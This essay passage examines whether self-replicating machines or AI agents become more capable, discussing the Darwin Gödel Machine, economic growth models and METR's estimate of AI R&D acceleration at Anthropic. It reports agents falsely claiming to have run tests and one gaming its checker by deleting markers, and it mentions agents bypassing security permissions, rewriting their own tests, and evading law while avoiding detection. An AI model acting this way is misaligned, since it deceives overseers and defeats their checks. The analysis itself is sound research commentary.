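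The first is computation. A short program that contains the rules of chess can work out the best move in every position with only a few pieces left and print the results as an enormous table. The table has hardly any more information than the program, since the program is a complete description of it. But if both play on the same computer with a tenth of a second per move, the table will give a perfect move at once, while the program will make mistakes because it doesn't have time to work out the answer. Capability has gone up a great deal while K has barely changed. Similarly, AlphaZero began with the rules of the game and a training program, and apart from some random numbers, everything it learned came from computation.

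This also answers a related argument that Yampolskiy sets out. If a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can, the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. That is true given unlimited time. But we compare machines given equal time, and a program that needs a month of rewriting before it can answer is less capable than one that answers in a second.

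The second way is to use data. The bound applies only to a program with no input, so it doesn't limit a machine that observes the world. If the parcel sorter collects 10,000 photographs of labels with the correct addresses, its successor can contain the information in them.

The third way is testing. A machine could generate 1,024 designs and try them all on real parcels. Identifying the best one for its successor would take only 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, but those bits might determine whether the reader works.

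K can also rise when capability doesn't, for example if someone adds a million random digits to the sorter's tape.

The bound does rule out some kinds of improvement. A sealed machine can't learn facts that it doesn't already contain and can't calculate, such as how people in a new town write their sevens. For a task that depends on such facts, the machine needs observations from outside as well as computation.

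### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues describe a self-improving program they built that replaces proofs with tests. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent can change this surrounding program, but the language model stays the same.

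In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it records of a task it failed. The agent proposes a change to its own code and makes it. The system then tests the new agent on a set of programming problems and, if the agent still works, adds it to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These gains came from practical changes, such as having the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or try several solutions and choose the best.

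The team then removed parts of the system to see whether they mattered. In one version, the original agent wrote all the changes, so later agents became better at coding but never used that skill to modify themselves. Another version had no archive, so each round had to build on the latest agent. Both versions improved less than the full system.

The first comparison matters more here. Much like the test for recursive improvement that Han and colleagues proposed, it compares an old way of making improvements with a new one. The result suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents, as Good's argument requires. The second comparison resembles Lenski's Avida experiment, where some steps on the way to EQU lowered fitness. An agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point for later improvements, and a system that keeps only the latest version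 loses it.

The evaluator also failed. Some agents claimed to have run tests they hadn't run, so the team added a check that looked for such claims in the agents' logs and asked the system to reduce them. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers the check relied on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produces a family tree of agents, but it doesn't depend on self-replication, because software outside the agents copies and stores their code. An agent that could copy itself would get no credit for it. People supplied the benchmark and the method for choosing parents, and both stayed fixed.

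Later systems have changed those fixed parts. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which appeared in late 2025, chooses parents by estimating the long-term promise of each agent's whole line of descent, according to Jiang Zhang and colleagues. Suppose one agent scores 42 but its descendants average 38, while another scores 40 and its descendants average 45. A search based only on the agents' own scores would choose the first, whereas the Huxley Gödel Machine would choose the second.

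In *Hyperagents* (2026), Jenny Zhang and colleagues went further and made the improvement procedure editable. They combined the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies it in a single program, which can rewrite both. The system worked on several kinds of task besides coding, including reviewing papers and grading mathematics. It also built tools for making later improvements, such as lasting memory and performance tracking, and these still helped when the team moved them to a different kind of task. This is stronger evidence of recursive improvement than a rising score on one benchmark, because the ability to improve carried over.

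The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) changes the evaluator too. Agents and evaluators evolve together, in separate periods that keep the standard of comparison stable for a while. This could help once agents have outgrown a fixed benchmark. But *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that if a system revises its evaluator using work that the same evaluator selected, the evaluator's blind spots may get worse with each round. Finding out whether the agents have improved still requires an independent test.

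### What agents complete unaided

AI companies use a much larger version of the same loop, with people and AI agents sharing the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents working unaided in October completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

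The share of tasks of the same length that agents finished unaided doubled in seven months. This is a rapid gain in capability, but it doesn't directly measure recursive improvement, because someone had already chosen the tasks and decided how they fitted into a larger project. To find out how much the agents' work improves the next generation of agents, we would also need to know what that generation would have been like without that work.

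Anthropic has published the share of its model research and development that its Claude models lead, which is 26 per cent according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, though people still supervise it. This share isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46 per cent, which is a success rate on tasks of a certain length.

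The companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune, some include any feedback from AI that helps improve a model, while others require the AI to do the whole job autonomously. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the looser definition. Neither company's figures show that self-improvement in the stricter sense has begun.

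### Single, lasting and recursive improvements

A more useful approach is to ask what a system keeps from each improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* distinguishes three cases, which a coding agent can illustrate:

- **Local improvement.** The agent's program fails a test, so the agent fixes it. When the session ends, the agent forgets what it did.
- **Persistent adaptation.** The agent saves the fix as a reusable skill and does better the next time it meets a similar bug.
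- **Recursive development.** The agent changes how it decides which fixes to save or how it tests them, which affects everything it learns afterwards.

Self-Refine produces local improvements, and Samuel's checkers program produced persistent ones. *Hyperagents* describes a clear example of recursive improvement, a system that rewrites its own improvement procedure.

A system can also be advanced in one respect and limited in another. The same survey therefore considers how long a change lasts, how much of the system it can affect, and how much of the loop runs without outside help. Samuel's program could play and learn for hours by itself, but it could change only its weights and its choice of features. A company's research department needs people to make changes, but they can change almost anything about its models, including the tests.

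Zhang and colleagues classify systems by which part changes: the prompt, the memory, the model's weights or the code around the model. They also apply Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which works within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which is recursive. In July 2026, they judged that virtually all current systems showed weak self-improvement and that no deployed system had convincingly achieved the strong kind.

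These classifications don't require a change to be an improvement. "Recursive development" means only that a system has changed the procedures behind its future updates. An agent that saves a way of getting around security permissions because it led to a high score has adapted persistently, and one that rewrites its own tests so that it always passes them has developed recursively, but neither change has to make the agent better at its work. To call a change recursive self-improvement, we also have to show that it makes later improvements larger or easier to find.

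### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues think that most current systems stop improving because they cannot simulate their own operation and use the results to choose what to change. They conjecture that only a system with this ability can keep improving itself recursively, and they propose an "introspection threshold" by analogy with von Neumann's critical size.

Their formal version combines three procedures:

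f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T

The functions apply from right to left: f_T simulates a program for at most T steps, V evaluates what happened, and M modifies the program in response. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program ω that behaves like f applied to ω itself. When we run ω, it simulates its own code, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. If that version does the same, we get a series of programs, each of which writes the next.

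As before, M proposes changes and V evaluates them. The recursion theorem holds for any computable M and V, including bad ones. For example, M could delete a useful line of code every time, or V could give higher scores to label readers that make more mistakes. The theorem would still guarantee a program that makes itself worse, even though it has exact access to its own code.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the threshold doesn't guarantee better performance, which they say also depends on the evaluator, the system's objective and the way it modifies itself. They do prove that a program of the right form can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. But that includes all the worse programs, so, as in McMullin's network of possible machines, a path to a better one exists but something else has to find it.

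Self-reference may not be enough, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it is necessary for a finite, self-contained program that can direct its own modification towards any result. Such a program must contain a complete description of itself and the means to interpret it. They argue that language models don't meet this condition. A model's weights are far too numerous to fit in the text it can read at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights.

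Real systems, however, are not self-contained. When a company trains a neural network, a separate program calculates how to adjust every weight, and the network needs no description of itself. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read and edit their own code but not the language model they ran on, and they still became better at improving themselves. If the self-improving system includes everything around the agent, the condition is much easier to meet, because a company already has its models' code and weights on disk. The description would lack only the minds of the company's employees, who have been improving AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains.

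The evidence about introspection in language models is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on examples of that behavior. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage after accounting for similarities between models. Neither experiment shows that models with more self-knowledge improve for longer.

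Testing the conjecture would require varying introspection and evaluation separately. Researchers could give some agents full access to their own code and have an outside program modify the others, then give half of each group accurate tests and the other half unreliable ones. If there is an introspection threshold, the agents without access should stop improving even with accurate tests. AlphaZero, Samuel's program and the arithmetic of the parcel sorters suggest that accurate tests would matter more than access to the code, although none of them involves recursive improvement.

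## When more copies do speed improvement

If the engineer who redesigned the label reader were a program, a company could run 10,000 copies of it, and together they would probably find a better label reader sooner than one copy would. When a self-replicating machine can do research, copying it adds researchers, so copying and improvement look much less distinct.

Extra copies can help in three ways. They can produce more in total, as the parcel sorters did. They may be able to do things together that no single copy can. And if they can do research, they may discover better designs sooner, which is the only one of the three that raises c.

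How well a group of copies performs depends on how the copies differ. Suppose three sorters read every label and go with the majority, and each misreads 5 labels in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.7 labels in 100. But exact copies that see the same image make the same mistakes, so the group still misreads 5 in 100.

Many attempts at a hard problem can also succeed where one would probably fail. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance, 100 different attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, though an evaluator must be able to recognize it. One copy could make the same 100 attempts in a row, so with equal resources the group gets the answer sooner but is no more capable.

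### A growth model

Economists have a simple way to describe how the number of researchers affects progress. It comes from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied it to AI, as did Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With capability as the thing that grows, the equation is:

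dc/dt = δ N^λ c^φ

- dc/dt is how fast the capability of the best available design is rising.
- N is the number of copies doing research.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra copies help. If λ = 1, doubling N doubles the speed of research. If λ is between 0 and 1, doubling N helps by less than that.
- φ (phi) measures how the present level of capability affects further progress. Better researchers find improvements faster, which raises φ, but they have already used up the easiest ideas, which lowers it.
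- δ (delta) measures how productive the research is overall.

Ordinary parcel sorters do no research, so δ = 0 for them. Even if their number N doubles every day, dc/dt stays at zero.

If δ is above zero and N is fixed, capability's growth over time depends on φ. The table shows capability for three values of φ. In each case, capability starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
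|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | Infinite at year 20 |

When φ is below 1, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. In the first column, it has fallen to about 3 per cent a year by year 40. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next by so much that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. No real machine could do that, so the equation must stop applying before year 20.

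Copying has a limited effect on these results. If λ = 0.5, doubling N speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. In the last column, capability would then reach infinity after about 14 years instead of 20. But in the first column growth would still slow, because a single increase in N doesn't change φ.

Continued copying has a larger effect. Suppose N grows at a constant rate g and φ is below 1. The growth rate of c is δN^λ c^(φ−1), which can stay constant only if N^λ rises as fast as c^(1−φ). In the long run this gives:

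growth rate of c = λg/(1 − φ)

If λ = φ = 0.5, capability grows at rate g, so a research workforce that doubles every year eventually doubles the capability of its best design every year. If the workforce stops growing, capability growth slows as it does in the first column. Replication can therefore sustain improvement as long as the copies can do research and N keeps rising.

Better designs can also increase N. Suppose an improved program needs less computing power, so that a company can run more copies on the same chips. If N is proportional to c^η, the equation becomes dc/dt = δZ^λ c^(φ+λη), where Z is the fixed stock of chips. With λ = φ = 0.5 and η = 1, the exponent is 1, and growth that would have slowed down becomes exponential. With an exponent above 1, growth would be explosive. This is the best case for saying that copying contributes to recursive improvement, because each better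 design lets the company run more researchers. But η is above zero only because the design work makes the program more efficient.

### Estimates of λ and φ

Researchers have had trouble measuring λ and φ separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) by comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, so it is only a stand-in for c.

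A ratio of 1 fits both λ = φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, φ = 0.8. Doubling the number of copies makes research 1.41 times as fast in the first case but only 1.15 times as fast in the second. We can therefore learn more from the estimate about steady growth than about what would happen if a company suddenly ran many more copies.

Tadepalli estimates λη/(1 − φ), which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an estimate of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists other estimates of returns to software research, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The estimates are close enough to 1, on both sides, that we can't tell from these data whether progress would keep accelerating.

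Tadepalli also criticizes the Jones equation for treating weak researchers as a substitute for strong ones. According to the equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same criticism applies to copies of a weak AI model, because having a million copies doesn't help much if none of them can think of the right experiment.

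Tadepalli's own model therefore divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Running more copies speeds up those tasks, but people still have to do the rest, and eventually their work limits the pace of the research. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work. Sustained acceleration requires both the range of tasks and efficiency to improve fast enough. This happened in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, a figure that reflects uncertainty in the inputs and shouldn't be read as a probability. Efficiency, which determines how many copies the chips can run, was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them.

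Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how improving a model compares with running more copies of it. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Their figures imply that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to having 16 to 35 per cent more computing power for running AI researchers. The data are old and come from two separate studies, so the figure may be quite different for current models.

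### Duplicated work, experiments and chips

λ is probably below 1. Copies with the same training and instructions tend to have the same ideas, and a thousand copies that test one idea learn little more than one copy does. A manager can give them different problems, but only so many parts of a project can proceed at once, and some steps have to wait for others.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Copies of an AI researcher also run on chips, so they may take computing power from the experiments they are meant to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

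How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is zero, researchers and computing power are like drivers and trucks, and 200 drivers with 100 trucks deliver no more than 100 drivers would. If σ is high, careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments.

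*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, research labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on existing chips. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, σ is close to zero, so a shortage of computing power would hold them back. Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results. If that's too expensive, companies could at least ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, or with twice the computing power.

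Tadepalli's estimates don't resolve this dispute, because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what their experiments need.

The last limit is hardware. Copying a program's file takes little time, but the copy can't run without a chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. For comparison, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training human researchers takes years.

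Von Neumann's constructor is slower but doesn't depend on existing chips. Suppose factories could build more factories, along with the computers inside them, so that the number of AI researchers doubled every year. The table compares this with a company that multiplies its AI researchers by 20 at once and then runs out of chips. In both cases, capability starts at 1 and is initially growing by 10 per cent a year, and λ = φ = 0.5.

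| Years | c with 20 times as many copies at once | c with copies doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 30 |

Software copying is well ahead for the first seven years, and then the factories overtake it. The example leaves out efficiency gains, which would help both, and shortages of materials, which would mainly hurt the factories. AI companies today are somewhere between the two cases. They can copy a program onto any free chip immediately, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But people and ordinary factories make those chips, and Genewein and colleagues expect chip manufacturing to slow any self-improvement that relies on better hardware.

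### How much AI labor speeds up research

AI companies now have plenty of AI labor, and the most direct measures of its effect are reports from their staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite one survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. None of these figures measures how much faster the models improved.

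METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to answer that question at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

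METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

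METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it was substantially uncertain about this too. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on the dispute about computing power. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential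 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The public data have other possible explanations. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found an acceleration across the industry that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

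I think these alternatives weaken the exact figure more than the conclusion that progress has sped up.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than twice the research labor. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which researchers don't control, so their own contribution has to come about two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, λ, the exponent on labor, is 0.5, and labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so Cotra suggests that the required increase may now be about tenfold.

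But Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for each day that passes, not to giving each researcher a team of ten. A team has to divide up the work and often duplicates it. In Cotra's view, Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up this much by hiring any number of people. If so, the acceleration comes largely from the models' speed and capability, and less from the number of copies running. METR's estimate can't separate the two, because Anthropic's models improved in the same year that it ran more copies of them. A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and vary the number of copies.

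A doubled rate of progress also may not sustain itself. In the growth model with φ below 1, a one-time increase in N raises the growth rate of c, which then gradually falls back. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 how strong the feedback must be for progress to sustain itself. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index. With a return to research of 1, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, though it appeared to be increasing. METR's later findings may mean the gap has narrowed, but they don't show that it has closed.

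### Many cooperating agents

In the growth model, copies are separate workers whose efforts add up. Genewein and colleagues argue that large groups of AI agents could achieve more than that sum by organizing themselves, much as a research institute can solve problems that are beyond any of its members. They think such a group could become superintelligent even if each agent stayed at human level.

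They give several reasons to expect AI groups to work together better than human ones. Copying an agent reproduces its memory as well as its code, so a company could train one specialist and run as many copies as it needed. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people. The head of an automated company could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

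Genewein and colleagues also describe how such a group could improve recursively. Specialists do their work with fewer resources, the group spends what it saves on more agents, and the larger group can specialize further. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Here copying and division of labor together help give the group an ability that the individual agents lack.

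Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this division of labor is still shallow. Today's agents differ mostly in their instructions, and groups of them gain mainly by working in parallel. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that agents with the same training need some source of diversity, or their work will converge like the feedback between a microphone and a speaker.

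Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they kept going when an approach was clearly not working. If every copy has this weakness, a larger group will follow more dead ends at once. Agents have been improving quickly at research tasks, so the result may not hold for long, but better judgment would be a gain in c.

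The need for diversity is a serious objection to relying on exact copies, but groups that begin as copies can diverge as they work. Suppose a company puts identical sorters in 1,000 towns, and each collects examples of the local handwriting. Genewein and colleagues note that identical AI systems can pool what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that training would make to each one. Every sorter could then learn from all 1,000 towns, so the fleet would improve sooner than a single sorter could, even though none of them can do research. If all 1,000 sorters were in the same town and read the same labels, they would learn no more than one sorter would.

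## How popular accounts and risk arguments moved from copying to improvement

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, cites writers from every decade since the 1910s who feared that self-replicating machines could get out of control or even displace all biological life. Machines could do that by numbers alone. The further conclusion that machines get better as they multiply depends on a longer argument, with five steps:

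1. The machine copies itself.
2. The copies vary, and they pass their differences on.
3. Some variants leave more copies than others.
4. The variants that leave more copies are the more capable ones.
5. Greater capability makes further gains come faster.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Copies of a software file are normally identical, so the argument stops at copying. Spiegelman's RNA varied and competed, but the winners had lost most of their genes. In the growth model with φ below 1, gains in capability become harder to find and growth slows. If each of the last four steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the whole argument has only a 41 per cent chance.

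A writer can also expect machines to improve for a reason other than copying, such as their skill at design. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on design skill, so it doesn't need to show that copying leads to improvement. A fair judgment of a text depends on whether its author infers improvement from copying or gives a separate reason for it.

### Stories and popular science

One of the earliest plans for self-replicating machines involved no improvement. In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed machines that would do all human work and make more of themselves from moulds, so that they "may then be multiplied to any number required". According to Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, Etzler's financial calculations assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold each year. At that rate one machine would become 1,000 in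 three years, but Etzler claimed only that there would be more of them. Taylor notes that Etzler, writing 26 years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, wasn't thinking about mutation or evolution.

After Darwin, writers on self-replicating machines began to consider evolution too, though not all did. In Frigyes Karinthy's 1916 novel *Voyage to Faremido*, intelligent machines build others like themselves in a factory, first inspecting every part so that the new machine has no faults. Karinthy's narrator, whom Taylor quotes, finds this more reliable than human reproduction. The inspection is a kind of evaluator, but it prevents faulty copies rather than looking for a better design.

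The mathematician John Kemeny wrote about self-reproducing machines for *Scientific American* in *Man Viewed as a Machine* (1955). *From Idea to Reality* cites his article as an example of how von Neumann's ideas reached the public. The summary printed with the article refers to "a machine that will reproduce itself" and includes the question of whether man himself is only a machine. It covers copying but none of the later steps, which aren't needed for a question about human nature rather than machine improvement. It also mentions "brain" machines that already do much of man's daily work, so a reader could easily have pictured thinking machines that reproduce.

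Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, discussed learning and self-reproducing machines together. He treated them mathematically in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, and then for general readers in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). *God and Golem, Inc.* describes a separate mechanism for each ability. A machine learns if it adjusts its methods to do better by some "criterion of merit", as Samuel's checkers program did. It can't learn without a clear criterion. Wiener compared the lack of one to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning.

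Wiener proposed a method of machine reproduction quite different from von Neumann's. Someone feeds random electrical noise into a machine and records the output. Over time, the noise will resemble every possible input, so the record shows how the machine would respond to anything. Someone can then use the record to build a second machine that responds in the same way. The second machine may be built differently inside, but it does only what the first one does.

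Wiener connected the two topics through natural selection, which he called "a kind of racial learning", meaning learning by a whole species. He based it on three facts: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ in ways they can pass on, and some of these differences affect survival. These are the first three steps of the argument, and Wiener didn't skip the rest by assuming that variation brings improvement. He wrote that most variations "diminish the probability of continued racial existence". His comparison with learning is slightly misleading, because Samuel chose what his program should get better at, whereas a species "learns" only what helps its members leave offspring.

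The Soviet physicist and writer Anatoly Dneprov published the story *Crabs on the Island* in 1958. An engineer called Cookling lands on a small uninhabited island with crates of iron, copper and zinc and a metal crab that runs on sunlight. He says he has come "to test Darwin's theory". The crab finds some of the metal and builds another crab much like itself, according to Schlock Value's review, *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021). The crabs evolve, and in theory their military potential "could be unlimited", according to Larque Press's summary in *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018).

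Dneprov covers copying, variation and selection, which many works of non-fiction do not. But nothing in Cookling's experiment selects for good weapons. He scattered the metal around the island in heaps, some with all three kinds and some with only one, and had part of it buried. A crab will leave more copies if it finds metal quickly or takes it from other crabs. An army might find these abilities useful, but it also needs a weapon that attacks the enemy and spares its own side, and a crab gains no metal by doing that. According to Larque Press, the engineer soon learns that he was poorly equipped to play Mother Nature. Dneprov therefore seems not to share his character's faulty inference.

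### Replicators and intelligent machines as separate dangers

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a widely read warning about new technologies, in *Wired*. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that his main concern was "destructive self-replication". The inventor Ray Kurzweil summarized the warning more fully in his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000). According to Kurzweil, Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as "GNR" and described three dangers: pathogens that people could engineer in college laboratories, self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules and, if humanity survived those, robots more intelligent than people.

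In Kurzweil's summary, Joy treats intelligent robots as a later danger with a different cause, and doesn't argue that replicators will become intelligent. However, putting both dangers under one label makes it easy to assume that they have the same remedy. Kurzweil describes a safeguard for nanotechnology called the Broadcast Architecture, in which replicators have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending them. This would not stop a robot from designing better robots, because it doesn't have to copy itself to do so.

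Kurzweil also discusses computer viruses, which have been copying themselves for decades, although a person usually has to write each new one. He judged that defenses had largely kept up, despite fears that viruses would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they spread through. He also wrote that because viruses seldom kill anyone, more people are willing to "create and release them".

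Joy took the idea of molecular replicators from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that runaway replicators might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". Drexler kept this danger separate from automated engineering, his term for computer systems that produce new designs. A replicator needs a design to follow, and an engineering program can produce designs whether or not anything replicates.

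Drexler separated copying and improvement further in 2004, when he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't require self-replicating machines. He said runaway replicators were possible in principle, but nobody could build them "with today's nanotechnology toolset". A factory that can't copy itself could make the same products, and engineers or their programs could keep improving its designs.

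The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, makes a similar point in *Self-replicating machines and risk*. It calls self-replication "a poor criterion to use to judge risk" and finds it counterintuitive "if you try to view it as a capability". In the sense used here, self-replication is one ability, and a machine that has it may be bad at everything else.

The physicist Stephen Hawking spoke about both abilities in a 2017 interview with *Wired*, but reports of his words differ. The World Economic Forum (2017) quoted him as expecting someone to design "AI that improves and replicates itself", which would be a new form of life that outperforms humans. IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'replace humans altogether'* has the same wording and credits it to a local newspaper's account of the interview. A month later, *Stephen Hawking* (dryriver, 2017), a post on the technology forum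 Slashdot, quoted him as predicting "AI that replicates itself", with almost the same conclusion.

In the first version, Hawking imagines a designer giving the AI both abilities, so his argument skips no step. In the second, where the AI only replicates, he has no reason to expect it to outperform humans, because a self-replicating program could be as simple as a computer virus, his own comparison. To reach his conclusion from replication alone, he would have to add variation and selection, then explain why selection would favor capability. His 2017 remark therefore depends on the word "improves". In 2014 he told the BBC that AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", a remark that doesn't mention copying (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2014), so he probably thought of improvement as a danger in its own right.

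### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, treats evolution more carefully than the other risk arguments considered here. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) discusses variation, inheritance and differences in fitness separately before drawing a conclusion. He suggests that AIs could "make copies of their code and change any aspects of it", which covers copying and variation. He also expects companies to copy their rivals' more capable designs, so selection can act on AIs that never copy themselves, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

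Hendrycks concludes that selection will make AIs "selfish", meaning that they will tend to gain influence at people's expense. He doesn't conclude that it will make them more capable. In one example, he compares an agent whose rule is "don't break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Suppose the two are equally good at their work, but the second earns 5 per cent more, so companies run 5 per cent more copies of it in each round. After 50 rounds it will be about 11 times as common, relative to the first, as it was at the start, even though neither agent has become better at its work.

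Hendrycks does expect capability to rise, but because developers make AI agents "cheaper and more capable", as they already do. In his scenario, competition then pushes companies to give these agents more control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and adds another example of selfishness, an AI that helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand. In this example, design work produces the improvement, and selection affects which AIs end up with influence.

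Hendrycks skips a step only once, when he writes that the AIs least constrained by their programmers "will both improve the fastest" and drift furthest from their intended nature. The drift is plausible, since nobody is correcting it. But being free to change doesn't make good changes more likely than bad ones. The parcel sorters, for example, got worse when they kept every random change.

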